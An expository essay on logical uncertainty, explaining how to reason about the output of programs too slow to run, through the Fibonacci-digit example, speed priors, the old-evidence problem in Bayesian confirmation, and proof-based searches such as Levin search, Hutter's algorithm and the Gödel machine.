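# Logical uncertainty and learning about expensive computations through cheaper equivalents

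## Being uncertain about what a known program will output

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone can have a program's full source code, understand every line, and still not know what it prints, because running it would take too long. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski describe it as "uncertainty about computations". Mathematicians experience it whenever they hold an opinion about an unproved conjecture, and statisticians and philosophers have written about it since at least 1950. The practical question is how a person or a machine can form good beliefs about a program's output without running it.

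*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from the more familiar kind of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know its output, for either of two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss that the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, because thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, so someone has to look. Alternatively, there may be no coin, and the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has never learned. This uncertainty is logical, and the observer can reduce it by thinking longer, without making any observation.

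Most real doubts mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player does not know the other hands and also has not worked out all the odds. Two chess players see the whole board, so any doubt they have about whether a position is theoretically won is purely logical. The computation needed to remove a logical doubt varies enormously. A laptop can quickly find the 87,653rd digit of π, but no existing computer can reach the 10^100th. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people will give each of the ten possible values of that digit a probability of about 1/10. They do so even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π.

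### Why standard probability has no room for it

Under the rules of probability, the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 cannot have probability 1/10. Suppose φ is true. Then a long enough calculation proves it, so φ is a theorem of arithmetic and follows from any premise, including 1+1=2. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. So φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so φ has probability 0.

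The rule about A and B requires an implication that holds in every possible case, so this argument does not extend to the unseen coin. Even if the coin came up heads, 1+1=2 "implies" heads only in a loose sense, because there is a consistent case in which it came up tails. No consistent case has a different digit in that place of π, so 1+1=2 does imply the digit in the sense the rule requires. The theory therefore describes a reasoner with logical omniscience, one who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. As Yuan points out, any provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so coherent probabilities (those that obey the axioms and give every theorem probability 1) cannot represent doubt about a digit of π.

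Assigning a logical claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1, while changing nothing else in probability theory, leads to absurd results. Bloom and Demski consider the parity of the 10^100th digit of π and give odd and even a probability of one half each. One of these two claims is a logical falsehood, and in classical logic a falsehood implies anything, including that whoever takes the bet will win a billion dollars. A bettor who gives the falsehood a probability of one half and accepts everything that follows from it should therefore value the bet at half a billion dollars. The problem seems to come from combining a limited reasoner's doubts with an unlimited reasoner's inferences, since a bettor who cannot tell which claim is false cannot use its falsehood to infer that they will win.

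A similar difficulty affects the classic defence of the probability axioms, which is that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with observing in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is an implausibly strong standard, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the customer does not. Suppose a customer sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7 and the bookmaker has computed it, he buys the ticket and makes ninety cents. The digit could not have been anything else, so the customer's loss counts as guaranteed. To be safe from every such bet, the customer would have to be logically omniscient.

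Good (1950) already discussed this problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He admitted that his axioms gave the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7 a probability of 1 or 0, although 1/10 was the natural figure for betting. He suggested changing one axiom so that equivalent propositions would have to be equally probable only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 when somebody proves it, and a set of beliefs that contains a contradiction becomes unreasonable when the contradiction is found. Under the old axiom, the beliefs would have been unreasonable all along. Good thought this mattered in practice, since chess players and applied mathematicians regularly assume a likely theorem to save time. One of his examples is assuming that a term of a convergent sequence is near the limit merely because the last three terms are close together.

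In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. Ian Hacking opened a paper that year with Savage's passage, and replied that the same problem arises for any logical consequence of what a person knows, not just for digits of π.

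Hacking's remedy, like Good's, requires Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probabilities to assign before there is a proof. The objection matters a good deal for a program that needs too much computation to run, because we may never have that proof.

### The last digit of a Fibonacci number

The Fibonacci numbers start with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it, which gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. What is the last digit of F(1000)?

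The most literal program follows the definition of the Fibonacci numbers. Given n, it returns n if n is 0 or 1. Otherwise it calls itself on n−1 and n−2 and adds the results. It then prints the last digit of the final sum. This method, known as naive recursion, repeats a great deal of work because it stores no intermediate results. For n = 1000, it computes F(998) once directly and again while computing F(999), and the duplication multiplies at every level below. The total number of calls is 2F(n+1) − 1, so the work grows as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 each time n goes up by one.

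| n | Calls | Time at a billion calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.3 × 10^8 | a third of a second |
| 60 | 5.0 × 10^12 | about an hour and a half |
| 80 | 7.6 × 10^16 | 2.4 years |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 36,000 years |
| 1000 | 1.4 × 10^209 | 4.5 × 10^192 years |

Naive recursion is the *target program* here, the program whose output someone wants but which takes too much computation to run. A *substitute program* needs less computation and gives, or someone thinks it gives, the same output. The last digits of the Fibonacci numbers repeat every 60 terms, so a very fast substitute can divide n by 60 and look up the remainder in a table of the first 60 digits. Since 1000 is 16 × 60 + 40, F(1000) has the same last digit as F(40), which is 102,334,155, so it ends in 5.

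The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. Any two neighbouring last digits in the sequence therefore determine all the later ones, so if a pair recurs, everything after it recurs too. The sequence starts with the pair 0, 1. The terms at positions 15 and 16 are 610 and 987, which end in 0 and 7. This is the starting pair multiplied by 7, and every later term is the sum of the two before it, so the digits from position 15 onwards are the digits from the start multiplied by 7, keeping only the last digit of each product. The digits are multiplied by 7 again after every further 15 positions. The pair at position 30 is therefore 0, 9 (from 7 × 7 = 49), the pair at position 45 is 0, 3 (from 7 × 9 = 63), and the pair at position 60 is 0, 1 (from 7 × 3 = 21). This is the starting pair, so F(n+60) ends in the same digit as F(n) for every n.

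This proof establishes *equivalence*, which means that the two programs give the same output on every input. *Agreement* is weaker and means that they give the same output on a particular input or set of inputs. A program that ignores its input and always prints 5 agrees with the target at n = 1000 and at 8 of the first 60 positions, but it is not equivalent to the target. Someone who only wants to know F(1000) needs only agreement at 1000, but equivalence is often easier to establish. The proof above covers all inputs in one paragraph, while checking agreement at 1000 by direct comparison would require running the target.

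This target is slow to compute because the program is badly designed. A loop that starts from 0 and 1 and repeatedly adds the last two numbers reaches F(1000) in 999 additions. The usual way to distinguish the two programs is by whether they run in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If the steps grow as n², doubling n from 40 to 80 makes the run four times as long; for naive recursion the factor is about 230 million. Garrabrant and colleagues measure time against n itself, whereas complexity theorists usually measure it against the number of digits in n. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' more generous standard, the loop counts as efficient, but naive recursion still does not. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to sentences so that no bookmaker who chooses bets in polynomial time by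 this standard can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

Proofs also take time to arrive. A *deductive process* models this as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, where Dₙ contains everything proved by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a curated database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The sentence "F(1000) ends in 5" therefore appears on the day whose number equals the length of its shortest proof. A proof that traced every call of the naive recursion would need more than 10^209 characters. The argument from the 60-term cycle is far shorter, even in full formal detail, so the sentence appears long before day 10^209.

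A reasoner who has not found that argument is in a much weaker position, as the table shows. In an hour and a half, it can run the target directly up to n = 60, which is just enough to see one complete cycle. The next ten digits, from n = 61 to n = 70, would take about eighteen more days. By n = 80, a single digit takes more than two years. The reasoner therefore has to base any belief about n = 1000 on something other than running the target on inputs of that size.

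A reasoner's estimate of the slow program's output could rest on several kinds of evidence. The most secure is a proof of equivalence, like the one above, which lets the reasoner learn the slow program's output by running the fast one. Without a proof, the reasoner may still have a good guess at a substitute, and then has to decide how probable the equivalence is and how much to believe the substitute's answer. The reasoner can also use samples, either the outputs of the two programs on inputs small enough to run or a collection of similar mathematical statements that somebody has already proved, refuted or checked by computation.

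The reasoner can also estimate the output from the program's structure, without running the program or a substitute. Yuan gives the example of a very large number N on which one has run no tests. By the prime number theorem, a reasonable probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 2,300 for a number near 10^1000. Similar reasoning applies to the last digit of F(1000). Odd plus odd is even and odd plus even is odd, so the Fibonacci sequence repeats the pattern even, odd, odd, and F(n) is even only when 3 divides n. Since 3 does not divide 1000, F(1000) is odd and its last digit must be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Someone who began with a probability of 1/10 on each of the ten digits can move to 1/5 on each of those five, without running anything or knowing that the last digits repeat every 60 terms.

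## Judging a hypothesis whose predictions are too slow to compute

One can write a scientific hypothesis as a program that prints predictions, and judge it by comparing those predictions with what happens. If the program is too slow to run, this comparison is impossible. The standard mathematical account of learning from data does not cover this case, because it assumes that the predictions of every hypothesis are available.

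### Solomonoff induction

The most general version of that account is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. The hypotheses are all the programs for some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. A program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit of code halves its weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the prior probability of a string x as

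M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

M(x) is the chance that the computer would print x if someone fed it coin flips instead of a program. After x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

The sum also scores the hypotheses, because a program drops out of it as soon as its output conflicts with the data. Suppose that a 20-bit program prints 0101… forever, and that a 5-bit program copies out whatever coin flips follow it, so it represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. After n bits that fit the alternating pattern, the 20-bit program still contributes 2^(−20). The copying program contributes only 2^(−5−n), because n flips have to match the data. The two contributions are equal after 15 bits, and after 25 bits the alternating program contributes 1,024 times as much as the copying program.

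*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a strong guarantee for such weighted mixtures. Let a predictor's loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most −log₂ w. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−20), the excess is at most 20 bits.

Solomonoff induction can't be computed, however. Finding out whether a program's output starts with the observed data x generally requires running the program, and some programs run forever without printing enough bits to settle the question. The sum also ignores running time, so a program that needs 10^200 steps counts as much as an equally long one that needs ten. Solomonoff induction represents uncertainty about which program is generating the data but not about what a given program prints, so in that respect it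 describes a logically omniscient reasoner.

### Penalising slow programs

The usual solution is to give slow programs lower probability. Leonid Levin's measure Kt counts a program's running time as well as its length. If a program p of length |p| bits takes t steps to print x, its score is |p| + log₂ t, and Kt(x) is the lowest score of any program that prints x. A 100-bit program that takes 2^40 steps scores 140, which is worse than the 130 scored by a 120-bit program that takes 2^10 steps.

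Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) turns this idea into a probability distribution. It uses a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of length |p| ≤ i for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time, and each program's time doubles with every phase. A program that takes t steps to print x finishes in phase i exactly when its Kt value, |p| + log₂ t, is at most i. Programs that finish in later phases count for less. Filan and colleagues study both this prior and a simpler one, in which each program that prints x contributes 2^(−|p|)/t. Under the simpler prior, all the strings that no program can print within a million steps have a combined probability of at most one in a million.

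Speed priors predict well if the data come from a fast program. On a sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. But in general, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time and computing the simpler one takes doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

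One can also impose a strict cutoff. AIXItl, Marcus Hutter's bounded version of his idealised agent AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps in each cycle of action and observation. With or without a cutoff, any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, by an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. One can build such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of the bit it predicts. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable approximation to Solomonoff induction loses the one property that made the original attractive, its success on all computable sequences. He adds that the advice to "approximate" it gives very little guidance, since for any computable predictor one can choose a universal computer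 and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation.

A more basic objection is that a slow hypothesis can be true, and people can have excellent evidence for it. A full quantum description of n particles with two states each takes about 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No known method lets an ordinary computer simulate such systems efficiently in general, yet physicists don't regard this as a reason to doubt quantum mechanics. Under a time penalty, it counts against the theory. Suppose a program needs 2^n steps to print n bits. Then n correct predictions raise its weight relative to a fair coin by n bits, but the penalty lowers it by n bits, so the program hardly gains on the coin however many bits it predicts correctly.

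It is sometimes possible to find out what a program predicts without running it. Physicists solve the hydrogen atom on paper and use approximations for larger atoms, and the results count as evidence for all of quantum mechanics, including the parts that nobody can simulate. So even someone who only wants forecasts can't defend the penalty by saying that a program nobody can run makes none.

Even if all the plausible hypotheses are fast, finding them could take a long time, because there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits to search. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves that this search can be efficient if a fast randomised algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps. This assumption holds if NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, is easy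 on average. Most cryptographers believe the assumption is false, because it would rule out one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), on which modern encryption depends.

Suppose an unknown randomised program of s bits generates a series of strings within time t, and the algorithm receives them one by one and predicts the next. Under the assumption, once the series is longer than a constant times s/(ε²δ), the algorithm's predicted distribution at a randomly chosen point is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the series has to be about 1,000s strings long, times the constant. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), so with δ at 0.1 it can grow like a power of t^10. The theorem therefore removes the need for a long search among fast programs, but predicting with a slow hypothesis still takes too long.

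### Scoring a slow hypothesis through a cheap one

The hydrogen example suggests another approach, keeping the slow hypothesis at its full prior weight and getting its predictions from a faster program. Let H be a hypothesis whose program, the target, is too slow to run. Let G be a substitute program that a reasoner can run, and let a be the reasoner's probability that G agrees with the target on the data. That probability might rest on a proof or on a comparison of sampled outputs.

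Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.01 and its only rival, with 0.99, is that the data come from a fair coin. Ten bits arrive, and G matches all of them. If the target agrees with G, then H predicted the ten bits with certainty. If it doesn't, assume that H does no better than chance. Then

P(data | H) = a + (1 − a)/1024, and P(data | coin) = 1/1024.

Dividing the first by the second shows that the data multiply the odds on H, which start at 1 to 99, by 1 + 1023a.

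| Probability of agreement, a | Odds on H multiplied by | Posterior of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 103.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 921.7 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1024 | 0.91 |

Most of the increase in H's probability comes while the chance of agreement is still low. A one-in-ten chance is enough to make H slightly more probable than not, while going from 0.9 to a complete proof adds only 0.01. Doubt about agreement removes about log₂(1/a) bits of evidence, so when a is 0.1 it removes 3.3 of the ten bits that the ten observations supply and leaves 6.7. A speed prior penalizes the target's running time instead of the reasoner's doubt about its output, so its penalty for a very slow target would be far larger. The naive recursion for F(1000) makes about 2^695 calls, so the prior would treat it as if its code were 695 bits longer.

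The assumption about chance favors H. If H makes definite predictions and disagrees with G on even one of the ten bits, that prediction was wrong and the data refute H. Under this rule, the first posterior falls from 0.01 to 0, and the others stay the same to two decimal places.

Under the stricter rule, a match between G and the data supports H only if there is some reason, independent of that match, to expect G and the target to agree. Anyone who has seen the ten bits can write a G that prints them. Without a reason to connect this G with H, the chance that the target prints the same ten bits is about 1/1024, so H predicted the data no better than the coin did, and its probability stays at 0.01.

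G needs to agree with the target only on the ten inputs in question. The ten bits still count fully as evidence for H if G differs from the target everywhere else, just as the paper-and-pencil solution for hydrogen is useless for a large molecule. But the reasoner can't use G to predict the eleventh bit unless it also has reason to expect agreement there.

The data also affect the probability of agreement. Suppose that a is 0.1 and that, before the data, agreement is independent of whether H is true. Applying Bayes' theorem to all four combinations (H or coin, agreement or not) raises the probability of agreement from 0.1 to about 0.56, because G's success would be a strange coincidence unless H were true and G agreed with its predictions. So observations can change a reasonable person's confidence in a purely mathematical claim about two programs. Physicists rely on this when they trust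 an approximation more because its results fit experiments. But such a success raises the probability of both the theory and the approximation, and doesn't by itself show which contributed more to it.

### Old evidence

The data can also arrive before we know whether G agrees with the target. Suppose the ten bits arrived last year, when a was 0.1, and H has had a probability of 0.51 since then. If someone proves today that G agrees with the target on those bits, the probability of H rises to 0.91, even though nobody has observed anything new.

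Philosophers know this situation as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980 in a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian". His example was the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts a little more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity gives the right amount. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Einstein wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and physicists have generally counted the perihelion as the strongest of the three early tests of the theory. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory T if it raises T's probability, where

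P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

If everyone is already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1, so P(T | E) equals P(T). The precession of Mercury's perihelion was already known, so it apparently gave general relativity no support.

Glymour suggested, and Daniel Garber worked out in 1983, that what Einstein learned was a different proposition, "T implies E". A logically omniscient reasoner already knows this proposition and so can't learn it. Garber therefore partly relaxed omniscience. As *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) explains, his reasoner still knows every truth-functional tautology, meaning every sentence made true by its arrangement of "and", "or" and "not", but can be uncertain about other implications. Garber added "T implies E" to the language as an atomic sentence, one with no internal structure for the probability axioms to apply to. He then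 required only that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" also be certain of E. He proved that some probability function meets this requirement and gives every non-trivial sentence of this kind a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He also proved that, for any such sentence, there are infinitely many probability functions on which E is certain and learning the implication still raises the probability of T.

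Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, points out that this is only an existence proof, which shows that learning the implication can support T but gives no conditions under which it will. Richard Jeffrey proposed some in the same year as Garber. The main one requires T to be at least as probable, given that it implies either E or not-E, as it was before. John Earman found an awkward consequence in 1992. Suppose a scientist thinks T equally likely to imply E and to imply not-E. Since E is known to be true, T must be false if it implies not-E, so all of T's probability comes from the half of these cases in which it implies E. For Jeffrey's condition to hold, learning that T implies E must then at least double T's probability. A theory that starts at 0.6 would have to reach at least 1.2, so the condition cannot hold here for any theory whose probability was already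 above 0.5.

Earman considered assuming instead that the scientist is certain from the start that T implies one or the other. He rejected this on historical grounds, because Einstein's paper on the perihelion did not prove that his solution of the equations was unique.

Ellery Eells made a more basic complaint in 1990, which Howson describes as "selective blindness". Let T be "it is raining and windy", and let E be "it is raining". Garber's reasoner is certain that if it is raining and windy then it is raining, because that is a tautology. But "T implies E" is a separate atomic sentence, and the axioms allow the reasoner to give it a probability of one half. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits Eells with finding flaws in Hacking's remedy too, and claims that the logical induction algorithm satisfies several further conditions he set.

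Later replies keep Garber's idea but ask for less. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) replace "T implies E" with two looser propositions, that T explains E satisfactorily and that T's nearest competitor does. They show that learning the first raises the probability of T if four constraints hold, and they don't need to assume that E is certain. Sprenger imagines a scientist who understands the theories well but doesn't know the whole observational record, so that E can have a probability below 1. Let R be "T implies E". His theorem says that R raises the probability of T, given E, under these conditions:

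- If T and R are both true, E is certain.
- If T is false, R makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above zero.
- If T is true and R is false, the probability of E is below a threshold. When R is independent of T, the threshold is 1.

He motivates the second condition with the example of a friend who had to cancel a ski trip and says he would have bought a new jacket for it. You learn nothing from this about whether the friend will buy one now.

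The ten-bit example satisfies all of these conditions, with H as the theory, the ten bits as E and agreement between G and the target as R. Agreement makes the bits certain if H is true and doesn't change their probability if the coin hypothesis is true. If H is true and agreement fails, the bits have a probability of 1/1024, far below 1. The rise from 0.51 to 0.91 is therefore an instance of Sprenger's theorem. It also shares the theorem's weak point, which is that the calculation is for someone who doesn't already know the evidence. Einstein knew the perihelion figure in 1915, so it isn't obvious that such a calculation explains why his own confidence rose.

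In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney argues that the solutions by Hartmann and Fitelson and by Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they know.

Howson rejects the whole approach. He finds it bizarre that "T implies E", a disguised statement of arithmetic, should confirm a theory of gravity. He agrees with physicists that the perihelion itself supports relativity. In his view, discovering the implication caused the rise in confidence, but the evidence was the perihelion, because it was to be expected if relativity was true and very unlikely under the only rival theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*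 (2025) likewise holds that there was never a real problem, since Bayesian analysis compares hypotheses by how probable the evidence would be under each.

The ten-bit calculation supports Howson's view of what the evidence is. Only the data confirm H, through the ratio of the two likelihoods, and agreement with G supports H only because G matched the data. If G had got the bits wrong, a proof of agreement would have refuted H. But Howson's answer assumes P(E | T) = 1, and nobody could have given that value before Einstein's calculation. Howson describes how an ideal reasoner would respond "when informed that" relativity entails the perihelion shift. A reasoner who has not been informed still needs a probability for the implication. When the target program is slow, this part of Garber's proposal is unavoidable.

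Another common Bayesian answer is to pretend that every hypothesis was present from the beginning, so that each gets credit for everything it would have predicted. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Demski considers how this handles Dr. Bad, who cheats by presenting a list of all the orbits observed so far as a "theory of gravity". Under a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, he gains nothing by this. Each bit of data he copies into the theory makes it one bit longer, which lowers its prior probability by just enough to cancel the credit for predicting that bit.

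The penalty doesn't work for mathematical facts. Someone might claim to have a new insight into the primes and offer a program with an ordinary prime-finding routine hidden inside. The routine is short, so the simplicity prior doesn't penalize it, even though the program contains no more insight than Dr. Bad's list.

Demski also describes a "paradox of ignorance" that he credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose two reasoners wonder whether F(n+60) always ends in the same digit as F(n). The weaker one has to look up each case, and grows more confident as each one holds. The stronger one can work out the easy cases and gave them probability 1 from the start, so checking them can't raise its confidence in the general claim. It has to compute harder cases to become as confident as the weaker one. Treating all hypotheses as if they had been present from the beginning doesn't help, because the stronger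 reasoner was never uncertain about the easy cases.

The same difficulty can arise when a reasoner judges whether G agrees with a slow target. The reasoner may already know the target's outputs on small inputs when it first thinks of G. Conditioning on those outputs again changes nothing, but G's success in reproducing them is often the reasoner's best reason to expect agreement on inputs for which it can't run the target.

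## Searching for a proof that a slow program equals a fast one

A proof that G and the target give the same output on every input removes the need to guess how far they agree. But someone has to find both G and the proof. A computer can do this by brute force, trying programs or proofs one after another until one works, and the main question is how much time this wastes.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a method of this kind in 1973. Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time. It checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first one that passes. *Towards Practical Universal Search*, by Schaul and Schmidhuber, gives a version for a physical computer, which can't run infinitely many programs at once. This version works in phases, on the same schedule as FAST, the procedure behind the speed prior.

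Suppose we want a factor of a large number N, and some 20-bit program would find one in a million steps, including a trial division to check it. Levin search gives that program about a millionth of the computing time, so the search takes about 10^12 steps. In general, if a program of l bits takes t steps to produce an answer and check it, Levin search takes about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on N. If the best program's running time grows as the cube of the number of digits, so does the search's, even though nobody knew the program beforehand. But the factor is usually enormous. It is about 10^15 for a 50-bit program, and few useful programs in a general-purpose language are that short.

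Schaul and Schmidhuber reduce the factor by giving short codes to programs that suit the problem. They tested this on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One existing solver handled every formula but was slow. Another was fast when a solution existed but never stopped when there was none, and its speed depended heavily on its random seed. They gave the slow solver a two-bit code and the fast one a separate code for each seed. On 100 formulas, half of them without a solution, the combination was at most about three times slower than the better solver.

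Levin search depends on being able to check answers quickly. Trial division confirms a factor almost immediately. But if one short program prints 3 as the last digit of F(1000) and another prints 5, the only way to tell which is right, without further insight, is to run the slow program. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) gives matrix multiplication as another example because, as far as he knew, checking the product took as long as computing it. This is true only of exact checks. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying both sides by a random vector tests a product of two n × n matrices in about n² steps, with a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. No similar shortcut is known for most slow programs.

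### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's solution is to check the program instead of its answer. If there is a proof that a program p always gives the same output as the target, then p's output on an input x needs no further check. His algorithm takes the target and x, and runs three processes at the same time:

- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all the proofs in some formal system, roughly from shortest to longest, and reads the last line of each. If that line states that a program p gives the same output as the target on every input y, and that p takes at most t(y) steps, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
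- Process B also gets 10%. It computes t(x) for all the pairs on the list in parallel, with a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) for each pair, where l(p) and l(t) are the lengths of the two programs in bits. It keeps track of which program has the lowest bound so far.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound on x for one step, then starts again and allows two steps, then four, then eight, switching to a better program whenever B has found one. When a run finishes, C prints the output and stops everything.

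At the start, the best program is the target itself, with an infinite time bound, so C runs the target until A and B find a better one. C's output is correct if the formal system proves only true statements.

Hutter proves that, for every program p that has a proof of the kind A looks for,

total time ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

Here t_p(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute that limit. The limit is often a simple formula such as 2n³, which takes almost no time to compute. The constant d_p reflects the small share of time that B gives to each pair, and c_p is the time needed to find the proof. Neither constant depends on x. For large inputs, the algorithm is therefore about five times slower than the fastest program with a suitable proof, if that program's time limit is easy to compute.

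The factor of 5 comes from process C. Suppose B has found a program with a proven limit of 1,024 steps. C counts a run as finished only if it takes fewer steps than the period allows, so the 1,024-step period may be just too short, and C may need the 2,048-step period. By the end of that period, C has used 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps, almost four times the limit. C gets only 80% of the computing time, so the total is 4,095/0.8, or about 5,119 steps, almost five times the limit. Giving C a larger share brings the factor closer to 4 but increases the two constants. Hutter couldn't reduce the factor further.

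The constants are

d_p = 40·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) and c_p = 40·2^(l+1)·O(l²),

where l is the length of the proof in bits and O(l²) means at most a constant times l². There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of at most l bits, and checking each takes up to O(l²) steps. A and B each get a tenth of the time, which multiplies their costs by 10. C may also be in the middle of a long run of a slower program when B finds a better one, and this can increase the delay by up to another factor of 4.

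Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes fewer than 2n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes c·n^2.81 for some constant c. With the standard method as the target, Hutter's algorithm takes at most 5c·n^2.81 steps, plus a constant and a small term for computing the time limit. This doesn't help someone who already knows Strassen's method. But if there is an undiscovered method that takes d·n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies matrices in at most 5d·n² log n steps plus a constant. Later work has brought the exponent below 2.38, but whether an n² log n method exists is still an open question.

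Some programs have a proof of correctness but no known formula for a good limit on their running time. The running time itself can serve as the limit, but B can compute it only by running the program and counting the steps. The total time is then (5 + d_p) times the running time, plus c_p. If the program and the step counter together take 100 bits, d_p is about 5 × 10^31, so the algorithm has the same problem as Levin search.

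### The cost of finding the proof

Hutter's algorithm replaces Levin's large factor with a large constant, c_p. The table gives the size of c_p for proofs of different lengths, leaving out the O(l²) factor for checking the proofs.

| Length of the proof in bits | 40·2^(l+1) steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 × 10^4 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 9.0 × 10^16 | 2.9 years |
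| 100 | 1.0 × 10^32 | 3.2 × 10^15 years |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^302 | 2.7 × 10^286 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, and most formal proofs about programs are much longer. Finding a 1,000-bit proof would also take far more computation than the 10^209 calls that naive recursion makes to compute F(1000), so if the shortest proof were that long, Hutter's algorithm would get its answer by running the target.

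The proof search doesn't depend on x, so A can save its progress and continue when the next input arrives. A therefore spends the time c_p only once, even when it runs on many inputs. Hutter suggests that a good theorem prover could reduce this constant by replacing the brute-force enumeration. He also suggests, more speculatively, that proof formats that are exponentially faster to check might reduce both constants to their logarithms. Faster checking alone seems unlikely to achieve this, because the exponential part of c_p comes from the number of candidate proofs.

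In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) combines the two searches and claims a total time of O(l²)·t_p(x), with no exponential term. His algorithm sets a limit t of 2, then 4, then 8 and so on. At each stage, it considers all proofs of up to log₂ t bits, then runs, for up to t steps, the fastest program it has proved equivalent to the target.

The search time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the algorithm doesn't deliver the huge improvement that the claim implies. The algorithm doesn't consider a proof of l bits until t reaches at least 2^l. Chedid's derivation assumes that the search stops by the time t reaches t_p(x), which is false when p is fast and its proof is long. For a program that takes a million steps and has a 1,000-bit proof, his formula gives about 10^12 steps times a constant, but the algorithm considers that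 proof only after t has reached 10^301.

### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's methods never change their own search procedure, even when it is inefficient. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) estimates that their constants are typically far above 10^1000, and describes a program that could reduce its own. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

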